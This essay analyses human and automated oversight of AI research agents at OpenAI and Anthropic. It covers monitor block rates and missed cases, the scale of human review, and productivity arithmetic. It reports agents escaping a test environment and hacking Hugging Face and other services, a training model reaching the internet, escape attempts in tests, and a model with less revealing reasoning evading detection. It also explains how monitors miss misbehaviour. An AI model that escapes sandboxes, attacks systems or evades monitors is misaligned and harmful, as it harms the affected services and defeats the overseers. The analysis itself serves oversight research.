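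Pausing a training run when in doubt is a sensible default. An engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning may well be unable to tell whether it's real, and if she had to prove a danger before acting, she would often let the run continue. A needless pause wastes some chip time, but the team can usually resume from a checkpoint. The rule depends on her being able to stop the run and on her managers not holding false alarms against her.

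The stricter alternative is to have a person approve every action. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because the requirement would burden it, but simple arithmetic supports its view.

### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's first monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 370 a second. At ten seconds each, approving a billion decisions by hand would take about 2.8 million hours, a month's work for more than 17,000 people. Nearly all the decisions they approved would be harmless, which encourages automation bias.

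The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, which comes to roughly 21,000 blocked actions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. Reviewing only the blocked actions, at five minutes each, would take 57 hours of work a day, which is a full-time job for seven people.

The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. At an hour each, those 50 would take one person slightly more than a working week. Reading all 100,000 for five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about 200 people working full time. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, but at an hour per transcript it would need about 250 to read even a tenth of those flagged.

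The automated review largely determines what people know about the agents. It dismisses or sets aside 1,999 of every 2,000 flagged transcripts, and if it wrongly dismisses a serious case, probably nobody will read the transcript. A laboratory might therefore have its human reviewers spend part of their time on transcripts that the automated review dismissed.

The number 50 is also hard to interpret. Anthropic describes these as the highest-priority cases. If its staff take the top 50 or so each week, the number reflects how many cases they can read and would stay the same even if the agents behaved twice as badly. If the system escalates every case above a fixed level of seriousness, a rise from 50 to 100 would be a clear warning.

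### Why the block rate doesn't count missed cases

A block rate of one in 47,000 might suggest that the agents almost never do anything harmful. It might also suggest that the monitor is too lenient. Neither conclusion follows, because the number of blocked actions combines harmful actions that the monitor recognised with harmless ones that it mistook for harmful. These two invented months have the same billion decisions and the same block rate:

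| | Good monitor | Weak monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions attempted | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 19,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Total blocked | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1,000 | 190,000 |

To distinguish the two months, someone has to search the actions that the monitor allowed. With the weak monitor, a random sample of about 16,000 allowed actions would have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful action. With the good monitor, the sample would need about three million actions for the same chance. People can't read that many, so other AI systems have to do most of the search.

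OpenAI does something like this with its probes, sending a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the reviewing model. If the probes miss a problem that occurs only once, the sample has a 5% chance of including it, but if the problem occurs 59 times, the chance of including at least one case is about 95%. The reviewing model still has to recognise the problem, and if it misses the same kinds of problem as the probes, a larger sample won't help.

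A laboratory can also measure its detection rate directly by running simulated attacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on simulated attacks and recorded incidents among its methods, along with audits of current internal traffic. The tests give a detection rate for the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to include. Audits are slower but can find other kinds.

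### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the internal cybersecurity evaluations where the incident began. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, so improving those monitors without extending their coverage would not have helped.

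On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. Containers are isolated spaces where programs run, and models need them to practise tasks that involve running code. OpenAI later restored the service with many more restrictions. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring to more of the work.

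OpenAI staff examined each paused workload to decide whether it could safely resume. They gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the more secure environments. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large frontier RL run on 28 August, 39 days after the shutdown, under new safety and security requirements. It still held back some smaller experiments.

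OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. That would have left the team plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also strengthened the monitors in response to this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different one.

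On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic mechanism for stopping the run failed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it manually.

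Detection worked well on that occasion, and someone responded almost immediately, but they had no reliable way to stop the run. Laboratories could find this weakness in advance by regularly stopping real training runs as a drill and timing each stop, including at night, when the engineer who knows the manual procedure may be asleep.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A spokesperson said the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place. OpenAI itself decides when that condition is met, and outsiders can find out only when the company announces it.

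People have also struggled to keep up with the incidents that monitoring and later investigations find. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases, most of which aren't known to have caused harm. Even low failure rates can produce totals this large. In tests where the task was impossible without escaping an isolated environment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape 1.5% of the time. At that rate, 700,000 such tests would produce more than 10,000 attempts.

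Examining 10,000 of those attempts would take people nearly four years at 50 a week, the number of transcripts that Anthropic escalates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company's review was going more slowly than he would like. In one case, OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached the agency's website. Anthropic has commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, which adds reviewers.

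### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's restrictions varied widely in how they affected its use of computing power. Shutting down the container service affected every model that relied on it, and RL computing fell sharply. Between 20 July and 6 August, most Astra-class RL experiments, measured by chips used, tested the new safety and security measures.

On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and OpenAI required the model to run in more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But OpenAI reported that allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

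These percentages also reveal how OpenAI had divided its chips. Let *A* be the Astra-class allocation before the change and *B* the allocation to all other models. The increase in *B* equals 85% of the decrease in *A*:

0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*

So *B* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models accounted for about a quarter of the chips in these workloads at first and about a tenth a week later, while the total fell by only about 2%.

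The restriction achieved its immediate purpose of keeping a potentially dangerous model out of environments that weren't secure enough, but it did little to reduce total training and experimentation. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as evidence of how much a safety restriction can do at one company that supported it. A company that resented a restriction would presumably find other uses for its chips at least as quickly.

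The figures cover only one week and only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. They also count chips rather than research progress, which could have slowed by more than 2% because researchers who couldn't use Astra may have turned to experiments they considered less valuable. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should include what companies do with computing power affected by new controls. The two episodes in July and August suggest that stopping a service shared by many models slows research more than restricting one model.

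OpenAI estimates that its monitors add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models they watch, although this varies a lot between workloads. Altman said in an interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi that OpenAI had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work. For research and development driven by AI, the share was about 12%.

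### Astra's less revealing chain of thought

OpenAI's reviewing model and investigating agent rely heavily on the chain of thought, because it often explains why an agent did something. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) was fairly reassuring about one part of monitorability. It found that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, so they would have struggled to keep signs of misbehaviour out of it.

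Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. Astra's chain of thought is less likely than an earlier model's to reveal misbehavior. Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it can complete many more tasks without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have increased about tenfold. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

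OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide important reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning. A monitor could also detect many severe kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting every checkpoint of a training run, from the agent's actions alone.

Subtler cases are harder, such as when an agent checks a training run and fails to report a silent fault. It may have made an honest mistake, or it may have noticed the fault and left it out, and its actions would look the same either way. The chain of thought could help an engineer tell the difference, but only if it contains the relevant reasoning. This matters especially to people who rely on agents to debug training, because missing a fault is one of the most ordinary mistakes a debugging agent can make.

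Less revealing reasoning also makes it harder to measure whether a model behaves well. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of a simulation that used 54,218 past tasks from its staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, so part of the decrease could have come from Astra revealing less. Astra also did better in tests that measured the models' actions, so a real improvement is likely. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard cybersecurity tasks and planted a target that they weren't supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none.

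In September, OpenAI wasn't sure why Astra's control over its reasoning had increased. It was fairly confident that its grading hadn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, which was the fault Anthropic had found in its own training. The increase had occurred especially during RL, and it went together with the ability to solve tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI warned that if later models showed similar declines in monitorability, it would soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

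OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) has since offered a broader explanation. It found that models reason better without a chain of thought when pre-training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. RL and training on data generated by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers now expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale up, so they no longer treat the decline as peculiar to Astra.

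The study used these two abilities as proxies for monitorability and describes them as imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors, and that such control doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Still, the finding about generated data is a concern for laboratories that want models to produce more of their successors' training material, because this could make those successors harder to supervise.

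OpenAI is investigating monitors that depend less on written reasoning. Its activation probes examine a model's internal activity, but the company is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Developers could also choose models that are easier to monitor, such as a relatively small model with a long chain of thought. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which such a model sometimes matched a more powerful one with a short chain of thought. The small model needs more computing power for the same result, however, so a company that answers millions of requests would face higher costs and slower answers.

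## How the remaining human work affects the speed of improvement

Human oversight takes time, and the monitors that support it use chips that could otherwise run experiments. How much this slows AI development depends on how much of the work still needs people and whether the rest has to wait for them.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can be split among them. The parts that must run one step at a time take as long as before and soon account for most of the running time. The same reasoning applies to AI research if agents speed up some of the work while people do the rest at their old pace.

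Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and 10 of those went on decisions and checks that only people can make. Agents now do the other 90 hours of work ten times faster, in 9 hours. The project takes 19 hours, so it is about 5.3 times faster, not ten. In general, if people do a fraction *h* of the work and agents do the rest *s* times faster, the new time is *h* + (1 − *h*)/*s* of the old time, and the overall speed-up is

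1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

If the agents became 100 times faster, the project would still take 10.9 hours. Even with instant agents it would take 10 hours, so a human share of 10% limits the speed-up to ten. The limit is 1/*h*, and it rises only if the human share falls:

| Human share of the original work | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Instant agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
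| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

The human share of the work matters more as agents get faster. Halving it from 10% to 5% speeds up a project by 31% if agents are ten times faster than people, and by 83% if they are 100 times faster. A laboratory racing its competitors therefore has a growing incentive to cut human work as its agents improve. It can do this by giving people better tools or by dropping some of their checks, and the formula predicts the same speedup for both.

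The human share of the time must also include time spent waiting for people. Suppose an agent takes two hours overnight to find the cause of a fault and propose a repair, and six more hours pass before an engineer is available to spend ten minutes approving it. The engineer does very little of the work, but the wait and her review take up about three quarters of the total time. Making the agent twice as fast would save one hour, while having an engineer on night duty would save nearly six.

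### Several projects at once, and too few chips

Amdahl's law gives the time for one project, but a laboratory runs many. In the 100-hour example, the engineer is busy for 10 of the 19 hours and can spend the other nine on a second project. If she used to do all 100 hours herself and now needs only 10 per project, she can finish ten times as many projects, even though each one is only 5.3 times faster. Reaching that tenfold gain would take perfect timing, and she would lose some time recalling where each project stood. But most of OpenAI's researchers run at least four agents at once at peak times, so they are clearly gaining something in this way.

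Running projects side by side doesn't help when each step depends on the previous one. For example, a team can't choose the data for its next model until it has finished the small training runs that compare the options.

Those runs also take time that neither people nor agents can shorten much. Suppose human work takes up 10% of a project's original time, waiting for chips to finish computing takes up 40%, and agents do the remaining 50% ten times faster. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, a speed-up of 1.8. If agents also did the human work ten times faster, the speed-up would rise only to 2.2. A laboratory in this position would gain more from finding ways to learn the same thing from smaller runs than from removing its people.

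The law also assumes that every project needs the same mixture of tasks as before. In practice, people do more of the tasks that have become faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) relays an example from METR's interviews at Anthropic. A researcher there said that some ideas used to go untested because coding each one would have taken a day or two, and that staff now test many more with AI's help. The researcher's hours of thinking may produce more when there are more results to think about.

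### What eight times as much code implies

The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a note on what the eightfold rise in code implies for a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as Amdahl's law assumes, even instant coding could at most double both a researcher's output and the amount of code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Therefore, either researchers now use much more code for each piece of research, or much of the new code isn't equivalent to the old.

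Kwa's simplest model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, allows the proportions to change. A researcher's output is

*Y* = *C*^β × *O*^(1−β)

where *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that used to go on coding. If the amount of code rises by a factor *M* and nothing else changes, output rises by *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, that is √8, or about 2.83. Each doubling of code adds about 41% to output, since more code is useful but doesn't replace thinking.

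He then varied how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low value means that the two work like a left and a right shoe, so more of one is of little use without the other. A high value means that they work like butter and margarine. If AI makes each hour of coding *g* times more productive, and researchers divide their time in the best way, their output rises by

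*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

For each value of σ, Kwa worked out how large *g* must be to produce eight times as much code:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The last column hardly changes. Researchers would have written far more than eight times as much code if coding were both extremely fast and an excellent substitute for other work, and less if it were neither. The narrow range is partly a coincidence, because the result depends least on σ when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight. The range also holds only for β = 0.5, and Kwa is substantially uncertain about that value. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the simplest model would give 1.9 instead of 2.8.

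AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would be serious. When Kwa allowed for this, he got a rise of 2.3 to 2.7. His overall estimate was about 2.5.

The new code may also use more lines to do the same job. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic by the middle estimate, 1.83, leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and output then rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains the whole rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and that figure then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to 8 times.

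Some of the extra code may be barely useful. Kwa describes colleagues at METR who redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. People may also write more code because writing it with AI is fun. In the same 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They were using older models and had little experience with them, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on people's impressions of their own speed.

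Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion, and he published it as his own opinion. Claude checked the mathematics, but no other person did. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush found a doubling of a single researcher's output plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number. Rush estimated that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. In the simplest model, output then rises by a factor of about 1.6. His objection is hard to dismiss because the model doesn't account for whether the extra code was worth writing. Anthropic could answer part of it by checking how much of its new code is still in use a few months later.

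### A fourfold gain for staff and a smaller one for the company

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate than Kwa. Their median answer in a March 2026 survey was that AI had raised their output fourfold. On one reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this means Anthropic would be equally happy if it lost all AI assistance and its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considers a gain that large very unlikely. Employees may have been thinking mainly of the tasks for which they use Claude, or of work they wouldn't otherwise have attempted.

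Even a real fourfold gain for each researcher wouldn't make the company's progress four times faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that the speed of progress is roughly proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same chips, researchers who worked four times faster would make about 2.1 times as much progress. Kwa's 2.83-fold researcher speedup would produce 1.77 times as much progress, and doubling overall progress would require researchers to work about 3.5 times faster.

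This largely explains why Anthropic's official estimates were lower than those of its staff. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, the company wrote that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa points out that the method behind this statement isn't public. The exponents in Greenblatt's formula are also estimates, and would probably change if agents got better at designing small experiments to answer large questions.

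### METR's study of Anthropic

Models' test results measure progress more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but it did not test the unreleased models itself. It published its report on 5 November, and Zvi quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

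Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were actually 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one. According to Zvi, they had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that were then unreleased.

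An index like this has no natural unit, so a rise from 140 to 150 points may not represent as much progress as a rise from 150 to 160. That depends on how difficult the tasks are and how their difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that when METR varied its assumption about this distribution, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

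The estimated acceleration also depends on the earlier period. If the score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. But if Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow and 13 points a year would have been normal, the acceleration relative to the normal rate is only about 1.5. METR lists unusually slow early progress among the reasons it may have overestimated the change.

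The figure also covers only tasks that a program or a model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the gains may not extend to messy tasks that are harder to define. Much of the remaining human work is messy in this way, which limits what the study can show about it. For example, agents that rejected good research ideas too quickly in the shadow evaluations could still have raised a benchmark score considerably.

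METR gave little weight to staff estimates of their own productivity. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. In Greenblatt's formula, a true twelvefold productivity gain with the same chips would make progress nearly four times faster, well outside METR's range.

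The public can check only part of this because of Anthropic's redactions. Zvi notes that even the analysis of what might hold progress back is missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if faster progress is itself dangerous. But outsiders would need the missing analysis to judge how much human work limits the speed of progress.

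METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though Chan and Huamani report that AI companies give it access to their models. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic's statements may seem to contradict METR. In an August risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Zvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

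Anthropic's August statement is about the effect of AI, whereas METR's figure of about two is the total acceleration from all causes. METR estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of that acceleration by October and that other factors caused the rest. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the most important of these. If progress runs at 1.9 times its old speed and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raises the speed to about 1.7 times the old one. On these numbers, METR could be right that the speed had about doubled, and Anthropic could be right that AI alone hadn't doubled it.

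The public version of Anthropic's report sounded more certain than the private one. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for acceleration.

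METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into the models themselves, doesn't explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) suggests in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that growth in the computing power used for experiments may explain part of it. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments, because the researchers would otherwise have to wait for results. He calculates that counting this extra R&D compute as a separate cause lowers the share of the acceleration due to AI from 80% to less than half.

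AI's share of an acceleration in progress is hard to determine when other inputs grow too. Suppose AI doubles research labour while the company doubles its R&D compute. In Greenblatt's formula, the speed of progress doubles. With only the extra compute, it would be 1.37 times the old speed, and with only the AI, 1.46 times. AI therefore explains 46% of the acceleration if we add it first and 63% if we add it last. Both numbers are correct, and they differ because labour and compute make each other more useful.

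Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict R&D compute. That seems reasonable if the extra chips did contribute so much, since a government can probably count chips more easily than it can measure how much AI helps researchers. But his argument depends on how much R&D compute Anthropic added, and a strong incentive to buy chips doesn't prove that the company could get them.

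### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A twofold speedup doesn't show whether progress will keep getting faster. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes a wide disagreement among experts. Some expect AI systems to find algorithms that produce better AI systems, which then find still better algorithms, until several years of progress happen in one. Others agree that progress would speed up but expect something to stop the feedback, such as new algorithms becoming harder to find or improvements needing more computing power than anyone can provide.

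The disagreement is about two rates. Suppose each new model makes research *a* times as fast, while the next improvement takes *b* times as much work. Each model then takes *b*/*a* times as long to develop as the one before. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1.2, each takes 80% as long as the last. If the first takes six months, even an endless series of models would take only 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months in total. If *b* is 1.8 instead, each model takes 20% longer than the last, so progress slows even though every model speeds up research.

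An endless series in 30 months is impossible, because part of the work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose that for each new model, the final training run and tests take six weeks, and people need another two weeks to decide on its design and release. The laboratory could then produce at most about six or seven models a year, however clever its agents were. Removing the people would raise the limit to eight or nine. The human decisions would still allow rapid improvement, but they would lower its maximum speed and give people a regular opportunity to stop.

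Computing power needn't stay fixed either. Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.6 each year even if AI gives no additional help. Revenue from better models also pays for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he counts grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined growth rate rises even if neither company grows faster than before.

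METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

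Zvi says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, which has research at the company plausibly close to full automation by the end of 2027. Both forecasts depend on the last tasks being no harder to automate than the earlier ones. Anthropic's measurements of its own work provide no evidence about automating those last tasks, because none of the work had reached full autonomy. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real tasks at OpenAI and Google is another reason for caution, since a model can improve quickly on well-specified tasks and still need a lot of help in a laboratory.

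Laboratories could test some of this by giving similar teams different amounts of computing power or different generations of agents for a few months and comparing what the teams achieve. If a team did nearly as well with half the chips, that would be evidence that computing power is a weaker limit than Greenblatt's formula implies. If a newer agent saved a team many hours but didn't lead to better models, human judgement or computing power would be the more likely limit.

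### When a check saves time

Some human checks prevent delays much longer than the checks themselves, but Amdahl's law counts every human hour only as a delay. Suppose a piece of work has a serious fault with probability *q*, a check finds a fraction *d* of such faults, and each fault it finds would have wasted a time *W*. The check saves *q* × *d* × *W* on average, so it speeds up the work if it takes less time than that.

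If a training run takes 60 days and has a 10% chance of a fault that would make the result useless, a check that finds 60% of these faults saves 3.6 days on average, which easily justifies delaying the run by a day. For a two-hour experiment with the same odds, the check would save about seven minutes, so the team should just run the experiment and look at the result. For the repair that waits overnight for approval, the value of waiting depends on whether the repair can be undone. If the run can continue from a saved checkpoint while the engineer sleeps, and she can undo the repair in the morning, the team risks at most a night's computation by not waiting. If the repair would overwrite the only good checkpoint, a night's delay is small compared with the possible loss.

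The BLOOM developers needed nine days to repair a fault that had gone unnoticed for ten. Comparing the supposedly identical copies of the layers on the first day would have avoided most of the delay. In July, an attack by OpenAI's agents led the company to shut down its container service, and it restarted its large frontier RL run 39 days later. If someone had asked in June which evaluations ran without monitors, the company might have saved several weeks.

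A check causes less delay if work can continue while it is done. A reviewer can read the training code while the first small runs are in progress, and stop the large run only if she finds a problem. Checks are most useful just before a step that is expensive or hard to reverse. A laboratory with two engineers to spare would probably gain more by having them review the plan for its next large run than by having them approve a few hundred small experiments.

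As agents get faster, checking will take up a larger share of the total work even if nobody checks more. If a change used to take nine hours to write and one to check, checking was 10% of the work. If agents cut the writing to 54 minutes, checking becomes 53%, and if they cut it to about five minutes, it becomes 92%. Each change still gets the same hour of checking and takes far less time in total than before, so the higher percentage doesn't show that oversight has become excessive.

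Fast agents can also redo failed work quickly, which weakens the case for some checks. The 100-hour project took 19 hours with its human work and would take 9 without it. If half of all unchecked attempts failed and agents repeated each project until it succeeded, the average would be 18 hours, so dropping the human work would still save an hour. But agents repeat only the failures that somebody notices. A project with an unnoticed fault would count as finished after 9 hours, and its result could go straight into the next model.

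## Company policies and laws that call for human decisions

Competition will push a laboratory to drop human checks that slow its projects unless the laboratory is obliged to keep them. Suppose a team has an engineer approve each repair that the overnight agent proposes. If this is only a habit, the team can drop it tomorrow. If the company has publicly promised it, managers can still end it but may have to explain why. If a law requires it, a regulator can fine the company for stopping. At present, most human decisions in AI research are a matter of habit, some are promised by companies, and very few are required by law.

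### The decisions OpenAI leaves to people

In September, OpenAI wrote that people "still" choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. The statement describes the company's current practice and doesn't commit it to continuing that practice.

The list also leaves many decisions open to agents. An agent could restart the overnight run, lower its learning rate and skip a stretch of data while people made every decision that OpenAI mentions. It could also write the grader for the next round of reinforcement learning. These smaller decisions can change the finished model as much as the choice of research topic.

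Careful human decisions are also becoming harder to make. Fortune reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI in mid-August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. People who decide which results to pursue therefore have more results to review, and probably rely more on agents to summarise them.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki as writing that full automation would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people's long-term role includes "deciding what is worth doing". That is a reason to keep people in charge of setting the direction even if agents become better researchers, but it offers little guidance on who checks the work. In August, OpenAI said it expected models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models.

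### Anthropic's threshold

Both companies also have policies that tie extra precautions to thresholds, levels of ability or speed that the company defines in advance. The threshold for AI research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and Anthropic has measured itself against a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, describes how version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing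 ahead". Anthropic also publishes risk reports, and outside organisations review some of them. When Anthropic crosses the threshold, it therefore has to explain the risk and its precautions, but it is no longer committed to pausing development.

That became a practical question in November, when Anthropic amended its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. The amended filing disclosed that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, according to policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic hadn't found that any current model was over the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

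Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, so a warning in an S-1 doesn't always mean the company expects the problem. This warning is believable because, a few days after the disclosure, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

Anthropic also acknowledged that it hadn't always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again. This is partly because a company can measure a sustained acceleration only after it has lasted for a while. If the pace of progress doubled in January and the company needed six months of results to be sure, it would make a year's worth of progress at the old pace before applying any new precautions. A threshold based on a model's test results would give earlier warning, but test results measure the speed of research less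 directly.

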